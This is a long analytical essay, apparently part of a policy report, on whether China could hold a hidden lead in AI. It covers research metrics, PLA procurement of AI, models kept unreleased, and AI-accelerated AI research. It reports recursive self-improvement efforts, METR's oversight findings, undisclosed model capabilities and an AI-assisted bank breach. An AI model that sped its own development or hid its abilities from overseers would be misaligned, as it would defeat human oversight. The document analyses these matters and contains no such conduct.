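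Hannas and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They write that it is hard to tell how well robots transfer skills from simulations to the real world, and that the research might produce better robots without bringing AGI any closer. In 2022 they had partly answered the objection that plans are not results, arguing that a declared goal can help to fulfil itself by changing what scientists attempt. A declared goal may well attract effort and money, but Japan's Fifth Generation project had both and its approach still did not work.

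Embodied AI is also more closely tied to language models than the team's argument might suggest. The robot maker UBTECH relies partly on DeepSeek's R1 for the software that coordinates its machines. Pu Muming, a leading neuroscientist, expects a language model to serve as a robot's brain. If so, American companies with better language models could put them into robots too, and China's advantage would have to come from its robots' experience.

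### Overtaking on a bend or by changing lanes

Chinese writers on technology often use two images from driving. *Wandao chaoche*, "overtaking on a bend", means passing the leader on the same road at a moment of change, when the leader has to slow down. *Huandao chaoche*, "changing lanes to overtake", means leapfrogging, or moving to a lane where the leader's head start counts for less. Electric cars are a common example, because Chinese manufacturers could make them without matching German and Japanese petrol engines. People use both phrases loosely, much as the State Council used "leapfrog" in its 2017 AI plan.

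The plan aimed to gain a "first-mover advantage" (*xianfa youshi*). Hannas and colleagues take this to imply a lead that keeps growing, because advanced AI could help build its successors. That reads a lot into an ordinary business term, which can simply mean the benefit of being early.

More recent official statements favor exploring several approaches. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways". The 2026 Five-Year Plan, in the translation Qian quotes, directs researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and also promotes large general-purpose models. These texts are not evidence that Beijing has found a better approach, because a government that did not know which approach would work might sensibly support several.

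There is some dispute about the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". Hannas and Chang told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that they used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. Qian thinks readers could safely assume the weaker meaning in 2017 but not in 2026, because the new plan mentions AGI separately from general-purpose models.

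China's leaders also want more original science. According to *China steps up frontier science push with new program* (Ma, 2026), the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a programme in September 2026 with fewer preset targets, less emphasis on papers and more room to fail. The first ten projects concern subjects such as dark matter and synthetic cells. The present AI plans set quotas for robots and key technologies. If the academy's rules spread to AI, they would suit the search for an unusual method better than those plans do, and outsiders would have fewer papers to count.

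### Counting papers and patents

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, ranks countries by their research in "critical technologies". Its tracker uses the most-cited 10% of papers on each technology, as Coughter explains. The United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007, but in 2019–2023 China led in 57 and the United States in seven. ASPI then added ten technologies, and for 2020–2024 it put China first in 66 of 74 and the United States in the other eight, Asia Times reported. By March 2026 China was moving towards a monopoly in most major fields, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), an article in the institute's own magazine, The Strategist.

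One of China's 66 leads is in generative AI, the field that includes language models. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* lists it among four technologies in which ASPI saw a high risk of Chinese monopoly. Yet American models have stayed ahead of Chinese ones on broad tests. So in the one field where research rankings can be checked against model tests, the country that led in highly cited papers did not have the best systems. Part of the reason is that American companies keep many of their best methods secret, so researchers have no papers on them to cite.

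However, the tracker's results give little support to the idea of a Chinese leap in brain-computer interfaces. According to The Strategist, the United States leads in neuroprosthetics (devices that connect to the nervous system), the only technology in the tracker with no Chinese institution in the top ten. China may still be catching up.

Rankings also depend on what people count. In a 2026 listing by the journal *Nature*, China had 59,472 scientific papers and the United States 37,995, as Sahai (2026), in *How Leadership & Research Is Driving China’s Tech Ascent*, reported. That measures volume, which can give a different order from influence. Suppose Norland and Estmark publish 1,000 papers between them:

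| | Norland | Estmark |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 400 | 600 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 45 | 55 |
| Share of the country's papers in that top 100 | 11% | 9% |
| Papers among the 10 most cited | 7 | 3 |

Estmark leads on volume and on the kind of measure ASPI uses. Norland's typical paper is more likely to be influential, and Norland produces most of the few papers that are very widely read. An analyst looking for a leap should care most about the last row, but it covers only ten papers, so a single paper could change it noticeably. The paper that matters might also be too new to have any citations.

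Citation counts can also mislead, because researchers tend to cite their compatriots. Suppose a paper needs 40 citations to reach the top 10%. An Estmark paper with 32 citations from home and 10 from abroad qualifies, while a Norland paper with 12 from home and 25 from abroad does not. The economists Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that this home bias was stronger in China than in any other major country. When they adjusted for it, China ranked fourth in science as a whole, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. That result doesn't show how much the same adjustment would change ASPI's AI rankings.

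Patents are no better a guide to breakthroughs. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted more than 38,000 generative AI inventions from China between 2014 and 2023, about six times the American total. But inventors can patent small improvements, and Chinese inventors file most of their patents only at home. A company with a valuable training method may prefer not to patent it, because a patent has to explain how the invention works.

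### How different American research is

Even if all these Chinese programmes are serious, they would give China an opening only if Americans were neglecting the same ideas. The CSET searches covered Chinese work and included no matching count for the United States, so they can't show which country's research covers a wider range of approaches.

Some evidence suggests that approaches other than language models have been neglected. The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Hannas and colleagues argue that American companies seek quick profits and have made it harder for universities to pursue other approaches, whereas the Chinese state can wait longer for results.

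But American companies do work on the alternatives. Qian notes that Google DeepMind and World Labs are building world models, and MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, reports that Nvidia has released models and simulators for robots. The team's main example of a brain-inspired success, AlphaGo, came from DeepMind, which Google already owned when the program beat human champions at the board game Go.

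Small American firms work on brain-inspired AI too. Z Advanced Computing, for example, develops image recognition that needs little data and no advanced chips. Its founders told The Washington Times (2025) that a Chinese official had offered them $30 million in 2018 to move their headquarters to China. They refused, and later worked for the US Air Force. Their story suggests that Chinese officials were looking for such methods abroad as well as at home.

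Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it spends on these alternatives. Hannas told the newspaper that they might account for 30% to 40% of its AGI spending, but he based this on the number of funding items he had seen in official documents, which can be a very poor guide to the amount of money. For example, the $10.2 million Wuhan grant that his team once set aside was larger than the 69 ordinary AI-brain grants of 2018 combined.

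Other analysts doubt that China is seriously pursuing AGI. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2025) wrote that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy soon than about AGI, and Chan agrees. Eric Schmidt and others wrote opinion pieces praising China for applying AI throughout society. CSET responded that China was also pursuing AGI, and that Chinese scientists see no conflict between the two. A robot that earns money in a factory can also gather the experience that these scientists think AGI requires. Qian takes a middle position. She thinks Beijing is curious about AGI but not committed to it, and that scientists who are committed present their work as serving the government's economic goals.

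Official language may therefore now overstate the ambition of some robotics projects and understate that of other work. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that feeds its own experience back into training. The institute says the system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American laboratories would call this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The institute presented it as a way to meet the government's targets for adopting AI, so a search for the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement would have missed it.

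## Evidence on military AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also publish a good deal about the AI they want. Their purchase notices are better evidence than a national plan, because a unit that asks for a product usually has a budget and a specific use for it. But outsiders can rarely find out whether the product was delivered or worked.

### What an army needs besides a model

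Suppose Estmark's navy wants to attack one of Norland's ships. A satellite or drone has to see the ship, and a radio link has to deliver the picture before the ship moves away. A program has to recognise the ship. Then a trained crew has to receive the result, believe it and have permission to fire. If these four steps succeed 50%, 60%, 95% and 70% of the time, the whole chain works about 20% of the time. Improving the program to 99% raises that to only 21%, while improving the radio link to 90% raises it to 30%.

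The program also needs training data that commercial developers don't have, such as recordings of foreign submarines. A country could therefore have the world's best general models and second-rate military AI, or the other way round.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

CSET published its first large study of PLA purchasing, *Harnessed Lightning*, in October 2021. It identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and sorted them by hand into seven uses. AI accounted for about 1.9% of the contracts that the PLA publicly awarded between April and November 2020. Much of the AI was for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and helping uncrewed vehicles navigate and recognise targets. *Harnessed Lightning* estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US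 military.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked more closely at the suppliers. They searched PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 for keywords, had a language model judge which ones concerned AI, and checked a sample of its judgments by hand. They found 2,857 notices of AI contracts. The 2,090 that included a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. This total counts only published prices, while the earlier figure was an estimate for the whole PLA, so the difference doesn't show that spending had fallen since 2020. In the last eight months of 2024, the PLA announced 1,249 AI contracts, 20% more than in the same months of 2023.

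Eleven of the 15 biggest winners of PLA contracts were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Some probably have state backers they don't mention, but an analyst who watched only China's traditional arms makers would still miss many of the PLA's suppliers.

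Award notices contain little information about what a product is for, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied the requests that the PLA issues before it chooses a supplier. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, they collected more than 9,000 requests from the same two years and read a large subset. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others wanted programs that could recognise submarines from sonar, work out a satellite's orbit, or forecast unrest abroad from news and social media. One request was for a deepfake system with a library of faces, voices and text in at least ten languages. Some requests were more mundane, such as one for over 1,000 security cameras.

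Many requests concerned areas where the United States is strong, above all submarines and satellites. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months, so the PLA was probably trying out ideas rather than equipping whole units. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons.

Probasco and colleagues also used a broad definition of AI, which covers data storage and virtual reality, and included notices when in doubt. The counts therefore probably overstate how much AI the PLA publicly sought, but they leave out everything secret. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published such specific requests partly to reach companies it had not worked with before. If so, the records mostly show problems that the PLA and its usual suppliers had not solved. A secret laboratory that already had a working submarine detector, for example, would have no reason to advertise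 for one.

The PLA could also have planted false requests, knowing that foreigners read them, but faking thousands of small requests would be a laborious way to deceive them.

### What Chinese officers write about their own army

Chinese military writers are often blunt about the PLA's shortcomings. For years its newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Writers also often criticise "peace disease", the habits of an army that has not fought a major war since 1979.

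Probasco and colleagues think the PLA buys AI that advises commanders partly because its leaders don't trust their officers' decisions. This is risky, because an officer with poor judgement may also be bad at noticing when the program is wrong.

CSET also reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare in Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts who wrote them were less confident than China's leaders. They worried that the PLA lacked good military data and advanced sensors, struggled to test AI systems properly, and had networks that an enemy could disrupt. Most of these problems are the other links in Estmark's chain, and a better language model would do little to fix them. According to *Harnessed Lightning*, some officers also had serious reservations about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, although military laboratories were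 working on the technology for them.

Self-criticism is not entirely reliable either. An expert who wants money for sensors has reason to call the existing ones inadequate, just as the US Air Force had reason to believe in a missile gap. Some of the problems may also have eased since 2024.

Foreign crews who meet the PLA at sea and in the air can provide a partial check. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) uses interviews with military operators and officials from the United States, Japan, India, Taiwan and several other places to study whether the PLA is ready for battle. Foreign crews can tell whether a ship is well handled, but probably not whether software helped its captain.

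### The Pentagon's report and the 2025 parade

The Department of Defense published *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* in December 2025. In the summary, the department writes that China continues to accelerate its development of military AI, but gives no measure of the pace. It is more definite about the purpose, writing that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Most of the report describes 2024, so it was already old by AI standards when it came out.

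*China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, took the findings to mean that the PLA was relying more on AI. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, drew attention to the widespread removal of generals and admirals, including some removals that had not been public. These could slow the adoption of AI, since senior officers have to reorganise units around it, or speed it up if the new commanders have no loyalty to the old arrangements.

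China displayed some of its newest equipment at a parade in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets. Spectators could see what the equipment looked like, but could not tell how much the aircraft can do without a human controller or whether some of them were mock-ups.

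### Commercial models on military networks

The PLA has taken a strong interest in China's commercial language models. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen (article carried in the Taipei Times, 2025).

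The PLA wanted the models for very different jobs. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes one request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles and another for a system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range (a network on which soldiers practise attacks) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models.

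McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed chips. In one, a PLA laboratory wanted 16 Nvidia H100s for research that used DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen H100s are enough to run or adapt an existing model, but far too few to train a frontier one. The requests don't establish how many American chips the PLA has, but those that McFaul and Bresnick describe are not evidence of a secret military rival to DeepSeek. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from its companies, not its government. If that is right, the PLA's language models should be no better than the best models from Chinese companies.

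In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that PLA researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

The newest evidence is in a joint report that two House committees published in November 2026. An unclassified annex covers Zhipu, the company that makes the GLM models, and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the findings, people associated with the force's 1st Bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau's work to include cyber espionage, intercepting communications and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

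That same month, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, the model that did so well in cyber tests. The timing is suggestive, but the visitors may have been customers. In October 2024 the PLA had already asked for GLM models to run on a military office network.

The committees also listed other purchase notices. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to run models from four companies on an internal network with no internet connection. An army can use open-weight models in this way without the developer's help or knowledge. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

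### What is in use, on display or on order

| Chinese military AI | Date of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda aimed at Taiwan, made with generative AI | By February 2026 | Reported in use |
| American language models in defence research | July 2026 | Reported in use for research |
| Uncrewed vehicles and combat aircraft | September 2025 | Displayed |
| AI goods and services in 2,857 contracts | 2023–2024 | Ordered |
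| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | 2023–2024 | Requested |
| Cyber range that works with DeepSeek | March 2025 | Requested |
| GLM models on an office network | October 2024 | Requested |
| Command system that runs Qwen and DeepSeek | January 2026 | Requested |

The public knows more about American use of military AI, partly because the United States has been fighting. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that AI from the Pentagon's Maven project had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The US Air Force's uncrewed companions for piloted jets, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. China has had no recent war in which outsiders could watch its systems work, so the lack of confirmed combat use is weak evidence that it is behind.

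American adoption has been uneven. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy based on the view that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes some obstacles. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon reach its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or field equipment. Project ARIA, which the US Army announced in March, is meant to produce AI that works when an enemy has cut communications, but is still at an early stage.

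The Pentagon has also had difficulty getting permission for some uses of AI models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It then refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld that decision in September. The PLA does not need a developer's agreement to use a model whose weights it has downloaded. The American armed forces could also use open-weight models, although Congress has banned them from using DeepSeek's.

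### Whether a few months' lead matters

The Cipher Brief calls the American lead in models "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. Horowitz's theory about the difficulty of reorganising an army supports this view.

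However, slow absorption alone does not cancel a lead. Suppose Norland gets a new model in January 2027 and Estmark gets an equally good one that July. If both armies need three years to put it into service, Norland's is ready in January 2030 and Estmark's in July 2030, so Norland is still six months ahead. If Estmark's army needs only two years, it is ready in July 2029, six months before Norland's. The outcome therefore depends on the difference between the two armies' speeds, which nobody has measured for the United States and China. Purchase notices can't provide it, because they rarely show when a unit started using what it bought.

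A small lead could also become unimportant if better models stopped improving performance on military tasks. A program that already recognises 95% of ships, for example, has little room to improve, though campaign planning has no such obvious limit.

Cyber attacks can need much less absorption, because the attacker doesn't have to equip a fleet or retrain an army. In the foreword to their report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, which occurred within days of one another in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese-made security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

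Switching off an enemy's air defences at a chosen hour is still harder than breaking into banks, because an army has to get into the right networks beforehand, learn how they work and stay hidden. But China already has people who can do this. According to the Pentagon's report, campaigns such as Volt Typhoon had "burrowed into" critical American infrastructure in 2024, before any of the current models existed. A unit like that could probably make good use of a better model within weeks.

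Defenders are slower, because thousands of organisations have to repair their own systems. Suppose a new model finds 100 serious flaws in Norland's software, and Norland repairs ten a month. If Estmark gets an equally good model four months later, 60 flaws remain. If it takes eight months, only 20 remain. The sceptics may well be right about tanks and drone swarms, but in cyber security a lead of a few months can make a large difference if the leader uses the time for repairs.

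### Improvements that nobody can photograph

An army can also improve its existing weapons by changing their software. China had to send a rocket around the world to test its orbital glider in 2021, but it could update the software in the drones from the 2025 parade overnight without changing how they look.

Sonar is a good example, because the PLA has asked for programs that detect submarines better and help torpedoes home in on them. If a new program doubled the range at which one of its ships could detect a certain submarine, from 10 kilometres to 20, the ship could search four times as much sea at once. It would look the same from above and patrol the same route, and the navy would have bought no new hull or chip factory that an analyst could count.

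The PLA would still need recordings of foreign submarines and trials at sea. A foreign submarine's crew might eventually notice Chinese ships following them more often. But if the PLA kept the new program switched off near foreign vessels, the crew would have nothing to report until a war began.

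## Capabilities kept inside laboratories

Every frontier model exists for a while before outsiders can use it, while the developer finishes training it, checks it for dangerous abilities and finds enough chips to serve customers. The developer's own staff can often use the model during this time. The *holding time* is the period between a developer reaching a level of capability and releasing a model that has it. Public comparisons of American and Chinese models omit this period because they use release dates.

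### What American companies disclosed, and when

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, about six weeks earlier. Outsiders had first heard of the model in late March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly accessible data store. As late as July, only some "trusted" American organisations had access to Mythos, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

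METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR listed four models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training one of them in 2022, "Model 2" in July 2026 and "Model 4" in September or October. Model 2 was therefore at least three months old when METR published the list on 5 November. Anthropic may since have released some of these models under other names.

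Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 5.5, the best public model in the comparison, scored 174.5. Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so someone who judged Anthropic by Opus 5.5 in October would have been about seven weeks out of date.

Both American leaders also made discoveries in cryptography with models that outsiders could not use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

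The next discoveries did affect cryptography in use. On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" about it and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

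Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name an algorithm, publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

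Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how long the companies held this capability or tell how practical an attack would be. It is clearer that the companies knew first and the US government second. Everyone else has learned only that the weaknesses exist.

Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third developer with a good enough model might too. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese laboratory found a practical way to break a common cipher, the Chinese state could read intercepted messages without the senders noticing. The discovery would not appear in benchmark scores or purchase notices.

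### The view from Beijing

For the Chinese government, the untracked lead would be an American one. An official in Beijing who read the December statement would have learned that Washington knew of a weakness that China might not know about, but not whether it affected SM2, China's own standard for digital signatures. SM2 relies on elliptic-curve mathematics, as Bitcoin's signatures do, and The Rupture Brief notes that the companies did not say whether that mathematics was affected.

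Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were already worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed its own Mythos.

Chinese testers also can't rely on the versions American companies sell. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber skill and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anyone who tested only the ordinary version would have underestimated the model. In June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government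 later lifted the controls on Fable.

Beijing gets some help from American openness. METR was allowed to publish the scores of models that Anthropic had not released, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company told METR it was taking out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese developers can learn from the assessment that Anthropic has sped up, but not much about how.

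### Correcting the public lag

Suppose Norland reaches some level of capability at time N and holds its model for hₙ months before releasing it. Estmark reaches the same level at time E and holds its model for hₑ months. Outsiders see only the releases, so they measure

public lag = (E + hₑ) − (N + hₙ).

The true lag is E − N, which gives

true lag = public lag + hₙ − hₑ.

Suppose Norland finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and Estmark releases an equally good one in December. The public lag is eight months, about what CAISI found in spring 2026. If Estmark released its model as soon as it was ready, it was 11 months behind. To have been secretly ahead, Estmark must have had its own model before January and held it back for more than 11 months.

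| Estmark's holding time | Estmark's true position |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months behind |
| 3 months | 8 months behind |
| 6 months | 5 months behind |
| 11 months | Level |
| 14 months | 3 months ahead |

The threshold can be lower for a single skill. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into attacks. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, so Z.ai would have been ahead in this skill only if it had held that ability for more than five and a half months before announcing GLM-5.3.

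The calculation assumes that the two models are equally capable, that the tests measure the ability that matters, and that each developer releases everything its model can do. If Norland sells a restricted version and keeps the full one, its holding time for the withheld abilities continues, and the true lag in those abilities is longer than calculated.

Holding times also have to stay fairly constant. If Norland began holding its models for five months instead of three, the public lag would fall from eight months to six even though Estmark had not gained. In principle, such a change alone could produce a fall as large as the one between CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

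Finally, the correction works only if Estmark releases the model at some point. It can't rule out a secret state project that never releases anything, because such a project doesn't affect the public lag. The need for chips, electricity and people limits such a project.

### Why a company would struggle to wait 11 months

Delaying a model's release is expensive for a Chinese company. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for costs, a company that waits 11 months can charge only about a tenth of what it could have charged at the start. It would also lose customers to other Chinese companies that released similar models in the meantime. Chinese developers have won users abroad by releasing cheap models that anyone can download and adapt, and they can't do that with a model they keep secret.

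The same pressure shortens the time American laboratories keep new capabilities in-house before releasing them. In September, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

The Chinese government could pay a company for the income it loses by delaying a release, or the company could keep its best model for its own use and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs. The company would then still earn income from sales, and outsiders would see regular releases of good models. Selling a smaller model seems a more plausible way to hide a lead than releasing nothing, though the released models would have to be noticeably worse than the hidden one.

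China also has legal means to enforce secrecy. Its law on state secrets covers science and technology, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep what they learn of it secret. In the summer of 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. This suggests they thought existing law did not protect companies' models well enough.

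Secrecy laws make it easier to hide a model, but they are not evidence that a hidden model exists. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme for far longer than 11 months, with many more people involved. However, its scientists could not leave to join a competitor, as engineers at Chinese AI companies can.

### What Beijing has proposed

Reuters reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two sources said the limits might cover both closed and more open models, and might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while developers of the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from releasing them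 publicly or allowed to release them only within China.

The government then took a milder step, publishing draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover deploying certain models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

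The strictest rules in China's draft export controls cover models that outsiders were unlikely to see anyway. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state media outlet Global Times, the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

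According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Foreign testers would lose little under these terms unless officials interpreted the prohibited categories broadly.

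Full closure would be much worse for testers. With the weights, CAISI or UK AISI can run a model on its own computers, keep its questions private and repeat a test as often as it likes. If it has to use a website or programming interface, the developer can record the questions, refuse service or change the model between tests. If foreigners had no access, they would have only the developer's claims and whatever Chinese users chose to publish.

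Closure would also make China look further behind than it is. Suppose its developers stopped releasing models when their public models were eight months behind, but both countries kept improving at the same pace. Six months later, the best Chinese model that foreigners could test would be 14 months behind. That lag is within the range Epoch AI found for 2023 to January 2026, so it might not seem suspicious. People who supported export controls could easily take it as proof that the controls were working.

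### When AI speeds up AI research

A hidden model can also help its developer build the next one. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AECI scores had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that. METR's best estimate of the ratio between the two rates was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

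METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Staff told METR that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but that they saw "signs of life".

METR also considered whether new tools and tests had caused a single jump in the scores. It fitted both a single jump and a lasting acceleration to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, then used each fit to predict the scores of four later models. The lasting-acceleration predictions were off by 1.9 points and the single-jump predictions by 3.9, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported. This is decent evidence that the faster pace has continued, although it rests on only four models.

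The size of the acceleration is less certain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic's employees estimated in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but writing code faster does not speed up every part of research equally.

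Companies can also be slow to disclose an acceleration. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version of the same report said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this in November.

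At AECI's two rates of growth, the same lag in months corresponds to these differences in capability:

| True lag | Difference at the old pace | Difference at the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 10 points | 19 points |
| 11 months | 14 points | 27 points |

Eight months at the new pace bring about as much progress as 15 months did before. If the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, they bring about as much as 11 months did.

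When the leader speeds up, the follower's lag in months stays the same only if the follower speeds up too. Suppose Estmark is eight months and 10 points behind when Norland accelerates, and Estmark keeps gaining 15 points a year. After a year Estmark is 24 points behind, but its lag has grown only to ten months. An analyst who tracked only the lag in months would see a small change, even though the capability gap had more than doubled.

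Estmark could also benefit from AI-assisted research. If the acceleration depends mainly on having good enough models, Estmark gets it when its own models reach that level. Anthropic's acceleration began in about October 2025, so a follower with a true lag of 11 months would have reached the same point in about September 2026 and would then stay 11 months behind. It might start accelerating sooner if its engineers could use the leader's models.

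To overtake Norland, Estmark would have to get more out of automated research. It would close an 11-month gap in 11 months if it improved twice as fast as Norland, or in five and a half months if it improved three times as fast. This could happen if Estmark found a much better way for AI to do research and kept it inside one laboratory. The public lag would then be a poor guide, because it would reflect the two countries' capabilities before the change.

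A shortage of chips makes this harder for China. One Anthropic researcher told METR that only ideas and compute now limited their work, and that writing code no longer did. AI agents that do research also use a lot of compute. In Anthropic's tests, Model 4 read about 10 million tokens for each coding task. Automated research therefore probably increases the advantage the United States already gets from its chips. A Chinese laboratory could avoid this disadvantage if it found a method that needed few experiments, and it would have good reason to use it for a while before telling anyone.

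## Which indicators would reveal a hidden lead

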